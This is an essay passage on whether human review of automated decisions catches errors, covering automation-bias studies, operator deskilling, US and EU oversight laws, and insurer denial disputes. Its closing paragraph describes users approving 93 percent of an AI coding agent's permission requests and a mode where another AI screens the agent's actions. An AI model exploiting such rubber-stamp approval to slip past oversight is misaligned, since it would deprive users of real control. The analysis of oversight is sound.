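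Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists did far worse with a wrong suggestion than with a right one. That group had only five people, and those who stay in a speciality for many years may have been better at it from the start. The participants had also begun with ten scans on which every suggestion was correct. Ordinary software demonstrations are often similar, and may teach people to trust a system before they have seen it fail.

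### The West Point cadets

A larger comparison seems at first to strongly support training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young adults in nine countries who had attended university. Participants saw pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually gave an opinion, which the researchers had made wrong about half the time, and participants could change their answers.

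In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions under pressure, and this may have helped. But nobody assigned people to that education at random or tested the cadets before they started it, and the two groups differed in many other ways:

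- The academy selects its students, so they may have been unusually careful or confident before they arrived.
- Cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The public managed 52 percent, barely better than tossing a coin.
- The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when people had much more experience of AI.
- The cadets all attended one American academy, and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the public.
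- More cadets had studied science or engineering (59 percent, compared with 36 percent).

The difference in practice scores is especially important because someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to her first answer when a supposedly trained system disagrees, so following it isn't necessarily a failure of judgment. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of AI. Their main model did not adjust for country or year, and no adjustment could separate the effect of the academy's teaching from the effect of its admissions. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively attribute the gap to the training.

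Once they had accounted for the other differences, the researchers also found that participants with more knowledge and experience of AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. In an earlier study of 9,000 adults, two of the researchers had found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much. If that holds for training, a short introductory course could do more harm than no course, but the earlier study didn't test this because it did not train anyone.

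The cadets may have spotted errors better, or they may just have followed advice less. They changed their answers less often than the public after every kind of advice, which suggests some general reluctance. But they were almost twice as likely to switch when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of the time) as when testing was still under way (4.6 percent), while the public made almost no distinction between the two. The cadets seem to have trusted advice selectively, though the "extensively tested" advice was wrong just as often.

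The study's figures on good advice don't resolve this. Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 percent of the easier rounds. Taken literally, this would mean both groups rejected around 90 percent of the correct advice, since only about half of those rounds contained any. The count almost certainly includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and so had nothing to change. To measure lost good advice, researchers would have to count only the rounds where the participant's first answer was wrong and the system was right.

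### Losing skill by relying on AI

Even a well-trained operator may get worse if a system handles most of the task. The clearest recent clinical evidence comes from Poland, where four centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compared examinations that the doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

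Before they began using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so other changes could explain part of the drop. The patients examined without AI may have been healthier in the later period, or the clinics may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised thousands of times, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something. That habit might fade after some weeks without it. The study did not track whether any patients developed cancer from a missed growth.

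Pilots have faced this problem for longer, and some of their skills last better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

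Reviewing a machine's output is mostly mental work of this kind, and it relies on a skill that people have less reason to practise when they use the system. A loan officer who has seen a score on every file for five years may no longer have a clear idea of what a risky file looks like, and a colleague hired last year may never have formed one.

Regular work without the system might preserve operators' skill. But if the AI finds growths that doctors miss, each patient examined without it so that doctors can practise takes a risk for other patients' benefit. Hospitals could avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, and banks could use old loan files in the same way.

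### A course that could show its worth

A useful course would measure the decisions operators make, before and after training, on cases where the right answer is known. The bank could run one for its loan officers in five steps:

1. **Test everyone first.** Each officer decides 50 old applications with the program's scores attached. Ten of the scores are wrong because the trainer has seeded errors in the data, such as a stranger's debt or an income with a digit missing.
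2. **Train half of the officers, chosen at random.** They work through other files that contain the same kinds of error, along with problems that the program fails to flag. The remaining officers wait.
3. **Give feedback after every file.** The officer learns whether she was right and where in the file she could have found the answer. She also hears about it when she rejects a sound score.
4. **Test everyone again on new files.** The bank records both the share of wrong scores that officers caught and the share of right scores that they kept.
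5. **Repeat the test some months later,** including a few files without any score, to see whether the improvement lasted and whether unaided skill is slipping.

The seeded errors need clear answers. The bank knows when it has planted a false debt, but it can't know which refused applicants would have repaid. People often do better the second time they take any test, so without the waiting group, the bank might credit the course with an improvement that came from familiarity.

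The bank should also compare groups rather than rely on one officer's result. An officer with an even chance of catching each error will catch six or more out of ten about 38 percent of the time, so a rise from four to six could easily be luck.

In real work, wrong scores may be much rarer than one in five, and people tend to stop looking for things they seldom find. Airport security services deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check during their shifts. A bank could likewise add an occasional fake file to an officer's queue, provided it removed the file before anyone acted on it. Unlike a classroom exercise, this would test officers when they are tired and busy.

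Some courses will fail such a test, as the short courses in comparing faces did. If the bank's course fails, the bank would have reason to stop paying for it and could use the test to choose reviewers from the officers who already catch the most errors without rejecting sound scores.

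## When does human review count as meaningful?

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer could realistically reach a different decision from the machine's and put it into effect. The reviewer must have authority to change the outcome, an understanding of the output, information beyond it, enough time, and no reason to fear punishment for disagreeing. The US and EU rules compared here all allow for rejecting an output, but none sets a minimum time per case or clearly protects a reviewer who disagrees with the machine.

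In the loan case, the bank refused an applicant who scored 52 because her file contained a stranger's debt. A reviewer without authority to overturn the decision could notice the debt and still have to send the refusal. A reviewer who didn't know how the program used debts couldn't tell whether this one mattered. One who saw only the score would never find the debt, and one with ten seconds per file wouldn't reach the page that lists it. Fear of punishment is easier to overlook than these obstacles. If the bank reprimands reviewers when a loan they approved against the program's recommendation goes bad, but never when they confirm a wrongful refusal, a sensible reviewer will confirm refusals.

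### What each rule requires

| Rule | Authority | Understanding | Information beyond the output | Time | Protection for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's facial recognition law | Yes | Periodic training | No | No | No |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if relevant | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes, including awareness of automation bias | Not expressly | Not expressly | No |
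| California's SB 947 | The employer may not use an output that the reviewer rejects | No | Optional | No | Unclear |

Washington's law is the least specific about the review itself, requiring only that the reviewer be trained and have authority. One expert told Quartz that the time reviewers have and the kind of training they get strongly affect how well they catch a machine's mistakes. Another critic, Jameson Spivack, thought the law would be more useful if reviewers had to follow something like a set of guidelines.

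California's privacy regulations also require the reviewer to analyse the output and "any other information that is relevant" to the decision, the National Law Review reports. A bank could hardly argue that the credit report behind a credit score is irrelevant. An employer might more plausibly decide that a job applicant's references are irrelevant to her aptitude test score, which would leave the reviewer with only the score.

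Article 14 of the EU AI Act, one of the postponed high-risk rules, requires developers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent and trained overseers and give them the necessary support, which arguably includes time.

But Article 14 mostly requires that people *can* step in. It doesn't require anyone to examine each refused loan. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border agencies.

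### Firing a worker under SB 947

Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on September 30, 2026. From July 1, 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. No other US state has such a ban, according to Tobey and colleagues. An employer that relies *primarily* on a system's output must direct a person to "corroborate" the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

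The law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with personnel files, witness interviews and similar evidence, or with the data that went into the output (GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). The second option could make the check almost meaningless. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes a company whose AI cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. Suppose such a company wants to fire a driver because the system counted 14 cases of tailgating. If the reviewer checks the system's log, she will find 14 entries, since the count came from the log. If she watches the video, she will see other cars pulling in front of the van. Both are data behind the output, so she could apparently comply by checking only the log.

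The June version of the bill was tougher. It required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer and also covered independent contractors and the "deactivation" of their accounts, which is how a delivery app dismisses a driver. The final law protects only employees and sets no qualifications for the reviewer, who could be the supervisor who wanted to dismiss the employee.

A fired employee receives a notice stating that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, but the notice need not identify the evidence. She can ask for a description of her own data, but the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law and can seek $500 per violation along with other remedies. Once these officials show that an employer used such a system to discipline someone, the employer has to prove that it complied or that it did not primarily rely on the output. An employer that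 kept no record of the review would struggle to do this.

The California Chamber of Commerce still complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" in the bill, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, partly because it imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported. The narrower wording probably helped the 2026 bill become law, but it also weakened the review.

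### The philosophers' version

Sterz and colleagues proposed a more general test in 2024. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise it as four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective:

- Causal power: she has the means to intervene.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and reduce it.
- Self-control: she is in charge of her own actions, and isn't exhausted or drunk, for example.
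- Fitting intentions: she is motivated to do the job properly.

Causal power corresponds to legal authority, while epistemic access covers understanding, information and much of the reason reviewers need time. The other two conditions go further than the laws. A reviewer in her tenth hour of work might meet every part of California's test and still be too tired to think clearly. She might also have a bonus that depends on how many files she closes. A law can't make her care about the applicants, but her employer can avoid tying her pay to speed.

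In four small workshops with computer scientists and psychologists, Faas and colleagues saw how hard it is for reviewers to stay motivated. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for errors the AI was likely to make, checking borderline grades, or choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Choosing easy answers is a poor way to find errors, because the AI may fail on the difficult ones. The workshops recorded what people did and felt, and can't show which approach would work best over months of real grading.

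The four conditions describe the overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This standard is closer to what an applicant cares about, but much harder to check. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that the bank's reviewers have authority and open the files, but not that they prevent wrongful refusals. Lawmakers therefore tend to regulate the conditions for a good review and hope that the results follow.

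### How much time is enough?

Suppose the bank gives one reviewer 400 cases in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each case, with no breaks. That might be enough to check that an application has a signature, but not to read a credit report and compare it with three months of payslips. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, she can do 40 a day and the bank needs ten reviewers.

The average can mislead, though. If 360 of the cases are simple and she spends ten seconds on each, she has seven hours left for the other 40, or ten and a half minutes each. The bank could also have her review only refusals. If the program refuses 80 of the 400 applicants, she has six minutes per refusal.

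The program can pick out difficult cases for human review by flagging scores near the cut-off. This finds borderline applicants, but it misses someone whose score of 20 is far from the cut-off only because the program confused her with another person. Reviewing a random sample of the supposedly easy cases would catch a few such errors and help the bank estimate roughly how many it was missing.

A legal minimum review time, such as five minutes per case, would be easy to enforce but crude. Reviewers could leave a file open while they answered email, and simple cases would take longer than necessary. It would make more sense to require deployers to record how many cases each reviewer handled and how long each one was open. An inspector who saw 72 seconds per case could then ask whether the reviewer had time to read the files.

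### Before the decision, after it, or across many decisions

Review before a decision can protect people who would never complain. It also slows down every decision and needs the most staff.

Reviewing decisions only on appeal takes less work because most people don't appeal. An appeal also adds the affected person's own account, which the first reviewer may have lacked. But that person has to know about the appeal, have the energy to pursue it, and live with the decision in the meantime. A worker who wins her job back after three months has still missed three months' rent. In California, where businesses can offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, the person who hears it must know how to interpret the AI system's output, according to Mondaq.

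Monitoring means reviewing many decisions together. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs. An analyst who compares a year of loans might find that the program underrates self-employed people. The bank can then improve the program for future applicants, but this doesn't help those already turned down unless the bank reopens their cases.

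Utah is trying three forms of human review in sequence, but not appeals. In a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and other topical products, without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, the physician reviews decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

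The first stage is too short to show that the system is safe. If it made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there would be a 61 percent chance of seeing no such mistake among the first 100 patients and a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one among the first 500. Rare mistakes are therefore likely to turn up only when patients may already be using the treatment. Once sampling starts, most mistakes will go unseen. If the physician checked 20 of 400 prescriptions a week, she would leave 95 percent unchecked, although she might still notice that the system was getting worse.

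This seems a reasonable risk for acne creams, because a patient can usually stop using one that irritates her skin. The same schedule would be reckless for evictions, because a review a week later can't return a flat to a family once someone else has moved in. The first stage is also less useful if the physician sees only the patient's answers to the AI's questions, since the AI may not have asked about an allergy.

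### Health insurers' claim denials

In two US disputes, health insurers had medically qualified people who could approve a claim, but patients allege that the review was still empty.

In the first case, ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used a program called PxDx to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The program flagged claims where a test did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Patients sued in California that July, alleging that the doctors never opened their files.

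Cigna replied that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. It added that nobody was refused care, because the check came after treatment. Patients could still be billed for that treatment. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others continue.

A fair argument for batch approval is that doctors who have decided a certain test is useless for a certain condition needn't reconsider the rule for every claim. But then the meaningful review happened when they wrote the rule. Their signatures on individual denials add nothing, and it would be misleading to tell a patient that a doctor had reviewed her case. Since January 2025, California has required a qualified clinician to consider the patient's own history and circumstances before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, which nobody could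 do in 1.2 seconds.

The second dispute is more about pressure on staff than speed. UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients' families alleged that the company stopped paying on the predicted date, even if doctors thought the patient needed longer. The news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If the report is right, an employee was formally able to override the program but would risk her job by doing it often.

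UnitedHealth answered that the program was only a guide for planning care, and that the company based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. Neither this ruling nor the one on Cigna decided whether the allegations were true.

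Appeals can correct few errors if few people use them. The complaint also alleges that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 90 percent rate can't be applied to the other 9,980 denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if a tenth of those denials were wrong, appeals would have corrected 18 errors and missed 998.

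### Who takes the blame?

A reviewer who can't prevent errors may still be useful to a company, because she can take the blame for them. The anthropologist M. C. Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the legal and moral blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them.

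A later case fits the argument fairly well. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved much of the blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to watch for driver inattention, a predictable problem when someone's job is to wait for a car to make a mistake.

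Gaube and colleagues also warn about overseers who have responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. The fair remedy is to match each reviewer's share of the blame to the time, information and authority they had. Excusing every reviewer would be a mistake, since people who expect to answer for their decisions may take more care.

California's legislature tried something like this for health care in AB 2575. The California Nurses Association and the state's labor federation sponsored the bill, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). It would have protected health workers from retaliation for overriding software that advises on care. CalMatters explains that it would also have stopped a developer or hospital from arguing in its defence that a worker's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that frees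 the earlier wrongdoer from liability.

For example, a program might recommend ten times the right dose, and a busy nurse might give it. California already bars the developer from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under AB 2575, the developer could not have escaped liability by blaming the nurse either. The clause did not shield the nurse from liability, so a court could still have held both responsible.

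Hospital groups opposed the bill. They argued in a letter to senators, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), that providers use AI to assist with care and not to make decisions about it. This describes some hospitals better than others. A nurse is under pressure to let the software decide if she has to justify in writing every alert she ignores but none that she follows.

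Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed SB 947. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. The objection is partly reasonable. If a hospital disciplines a nurse for ignoring a sepsis alert, someone has to judge whether ignoring it was sound, and a labor official is poorly placed to do so. But a panel of clinicians could make that judgment for the commissioner. The veto message did not discuss the liability clause, which did not involve the Labor Commissioner.

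Governor Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents this as "empowering doctors to make the final call". The unions had won seven of their nine AI bills that year, but their leader, Lorena Gonzalez, said there was still work to do on health care and human oversight (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Under AB 1979, a nurse keeps the right to disagree with the software, but if the hospital punishes her for it, she has to rely on older laws that were not written for such disputes.

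## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, miss many others, and sometimes overrule it when it is right. In several medical experiments, doctors who reviewed an AI system's suggestions made more errors than the system had. Review works better when the machine is often wrong, or when the reviewer has information the machine lacks.

### When review helps and when it hurts

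The effect of review depends on three numbers. The machine gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of those errors, and they wrongly reverse a share *f* of the machine's correct outputs. If each case has only two possible outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan, then:

> final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − d) represents the errors that reviewers miss, and (1 − e)f represents the errors they add. Suppose a bank's program decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 5 percent wrong. The table shows how two hypothetical teams of reviewers would change the result.

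| | Team A (d = 40%, f = 3%) | Team B (d = 70%, f = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program's errors | 500 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 350 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 285 | 95 |
| Final errors | 585 (5.85%) | 245 (2.45%) |

Team A leaves the bank worse off, although it corrects 40 percent of the errors and reverses only 3 percent of the correct decisions. The program makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a small *f* adds many errors. An auditor who looked only at override rates could hardly tell the teams apart, because Team A overrides 4.85 percent of decisions and Team B 4.45 percent.

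Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers are more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, where *e* is the program's error rate. If the program is wrong 30 percent of the time, they must be more than about 2.3 times as likely. At 5 percent the threshold is 19 times, and at 1 percent it is 99 times. Review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as programs improve, even if reviewers get no worse.

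The formula counts all errors equally, but some errors can do more harm than others. Suppose Team A's 200 corrections all reversed wrongful refusals, while its 285 new errors were all loans to people who could not repay. If a wrongful refusal did twice as much harm as a bad loan, Team A would still do more good than harm.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test scans. Radiologists corrected between 20 and 46 percent of the wrong suggestions, depending on their experience, but they also gave a wrong category for about one in five of the scans where the suggestion was right. By the formula, the error rate would be about 38 percent for the inexperienced group and about 29 percent for the most experienced group, compared with 30 percent for the suggestions themselves.

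These numbers may not apply to real hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system in this experiment was simulated. The researchers chose its error rate, and a product that was wrong on 30 percent of scans might not stay in use for long.

A second mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found a similar pattern in 2,760 decisions. The AI was right 73 percent of the time and the radiologists 64 percent. The radiologists were right in 78 percent of the cases the AI got right and 28 percent of those it got wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70 percent of the time.

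The AI still seems to have helped the radiologists a little, since they were right in 65 percent of decisions when they consulted it and 61 percent when they didn't. But a hospital that simply accepted the AI's suggestions would have made fewer errors. People who say that "AI and doctors work well together" often mean only that doctors do better with AI than without it. A human review requirement makes sense only if doctors using AI also do better than the AI alone.

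Experience may protect reviewers more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers judged brain scans, some of which an AI had falsely flagged. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw its false alarms. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions. With so few readers, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could have made a large difference.

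### The lung pathology trial

None of these figures shows how many of the uncorrected errors the doctors would have made without any advice, but a larger trial does. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that diagnoses lung tissue from microscope slides. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases once with the AI and once without it, with a four-week break between rounds. This produced 5,264 pairs of readings.

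The pathologists were wrong in 16.8 percent of readings on their own and 8.3 percent with the AI. The AI alone was wrong in 2.3 percent. Its advice halved the pathologists' error rate, but they were still wrong more than three times as often as the AI alone.

The AI gave a wrong diagnosis in 120 of the readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis was right in 26 of these, so *d* was 21.7 percent. In the other 5,144 readings the AI was right, but the pathologist's final diagnosis was wrong in 344, so *f* was about 6.7 percent.

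Automation bias explains only a small part of the *d* of 21.7 percent. The final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 readings, but in 81 of those the same pathologist also got the case wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the AI's bad advice turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one. Half of the pathologists did the unaided reading first, so the AI could not have caused their errors in that reading.

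Without the AI, the pathologists were right in 34 of the 120 readings, or 28 percent. People and the AI tended to fail on the same difficult cases, so even reviewers with no automation bias would have missed most of the AI's errors. Warning reviewers not to trust the AI can't help much with cases they would misread on their own.

The errors that count towards *f* were also mostly the pathologists' own. In 324 of the 344 readings, the pathologist was wrong without the AI and stayed wrong despite correct advice, which Guo and colleagues call a missed opportunity. An employer who saw only the final diagnoses could not tell these readings from the other 20, where the pathologist was right without the AI but wrong with its correct advice.

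The estimate of *d* is uncertain because the AI was wrong about only 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists. The pathologists were right in 54 percent of readings when the AI misjudged whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there, but in only 8 percent when it confused two types of lung cancer. The AI's developers also ran the trial. On some tasks, the AI did worse with slides from other hospitals. If its error rate rose to 20 percent somewhere, the same reviewers would reduce that rate only slightly if *d* were 30 percent, and would still increase it if *d* were 21.7 percent.

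The table compares the medical results. The final error rates for the study by Dratsch and colleagues come from the formula, and the researchers observed the others.

| Study | Machine's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (d) | Correct outputs lost (f) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% |
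| *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* | 27% | 28% | 22% | 36% |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | 22% | 6.7% | 8.3% |

### A 7 percent rate that is easy to misread

Some studies report a single rate of automation bias, which can sound reassuringly low. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 7 percent. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The researchers checked whether each answer fell on the correct side of 25 percent, because a genetic test may be unreliable below that share.

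In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert crossed the line to agree with the AI. This corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a right one wrong 38 times. The 7 percent is those 38 cases divided by all 560 estimates, including the many in which the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that experts accepted only 7 percent of the AI's errors. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line in 140 estimates, for example, those 38 cases would be 27 percent of its errors.

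When the experts had no time limit, the AI did reduce their average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. An employer who measured only that average would call the AI a success and miss the cases where a patient's tumour sample fell on the wrong side of the line.

Experts made half of the estimates under a ten-second countdown. The AI led them across the line 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but in those cases their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The experts also moved closer to the AI's number when they had less time. With only 19 cases in each group, the difference in average error could partly be luck, but it is a reason to worry about reviewers who have a minute for each file.

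### Which mistakes people notice

Reviewers are much better at finding some kinds of error than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly found by an AI, and the workers had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

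Workers caught 82 percent of errors such as mixed-up digits, and about 77 percent of errors where the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors they had to understand the reporting rules to see. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to a non-specialist, and 79 percent of workers rejected it.

A loan officer would probably notice a mistyped income more easily than a program that treats self-employed people's income unfairly. The typing error is visible in the file, but the unfair treatment looks like an ordinary prediction. Reviewers who score well on a test full of typing errors may therefore catch few of the faults that matter most.

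The scored part of the experiment had four wrong figures and three right ones, an error rate of 57 percent. The workers handled about two thirds of them correctly, so review cut the error rate to about a third. But people who make this many mistakes would make a program that is right 95 percent of the time much less accurate.

Beck and colleagues also tested some common ideas for making people more careful:

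- They required half of the workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so both *d* and *f* fell. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent compared with 66 percent, a difference that disappeared after statistical adjustment.
- They offered some workers a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10 percent, which made no clear difference. The bonus may have been too small, or the task too hard for extra effort to help.
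- They showed some workers three wrong figures at the start and others three right ones. This did not noticeably affect how they judged the remaining figures.

Workers who disliked AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Most of the figures in the experiment were wrong, which favoured suspicious workers. With a program that is usually right, the same suspicion could create more errors than it removed, so the result doesn't show that a bank needs to hire AI sceptics.

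### Hotline staff and judges

Reviewers in real jobs may have information that a machine lacks, and experiments often leave that information out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide which reports to investigate with the help of a program that scores the risk to the child. Some of the scores they saw were wrong.

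The staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did this partly by using their own experience and outside information to investigate reports with low scores, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. A caller might mention a detail that isn't in any database.

This is some of the best evidence in favour of review, because the errors were real and the staff were not taking part in an experiment. It also shows a benefit that ordinary accuracy trials can miss. If a program works well for a year and then produces bad scores after a technical fault, an experienced reviewer may notice the problem before an engineer does. The finding doesn't show that children were safer, however, since even a correct score is only a prediction.

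Judges have done less well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90 percent of the judges they studied made worse bail decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent made better decisions than the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of relevant information that it didn't have, and to overreact less to striking details of a case.

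An average across all judges would hide this difference. A court could reduce errors by letting only the best judges override the algorithm, but finding them is difficult because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back to court if released. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate this with statistical methods.

A judge can also do better than the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in which one judge received risk scores for some defendants and not for others. The scores did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and following the scores alone would have given worse results than the judge's decisions did.

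### Reviewing a discriminatory system

Human review is especially weak against discrimination that shows up only across many cases. The European Commission's research centre tested this with 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Some participants received recommendations from an AI that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair.

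Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. They made less biased decisions with the fair AI, but their own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

The result isn't surprising, because a reviewer who sees one rejected woman can't know that the program would have accepted an otherwise identical man. Bias audits are meant to detect that kind of difference.

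### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This happened mainly when they were making decisions, and results were better when they were creating content, such as writing. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

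The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they used much weaker AI than people use now. The conclusion is probably more worrying for human review today, because AI now outperforms people at more tasks. The lung pathology trial is consistent with this pattern.

Human review can be worth keeping even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate. An applicant may want to explain her situation to somebody who can act on it, and a hospital may want a doctor who can stop using a faulty system. But if a law presents review as a way to reduce errors, lawmakers should be able to say why they expect the reviewer to do better than the machine on the decisions the reviewer overrides.

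### Approving what AI agents do

Millions of people now review an AI's actions at their own computers. AI agents that write software can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests. The company saw a risk that people would stop paying attention, so it introduced a mode in which another AI model screens the actions instead.

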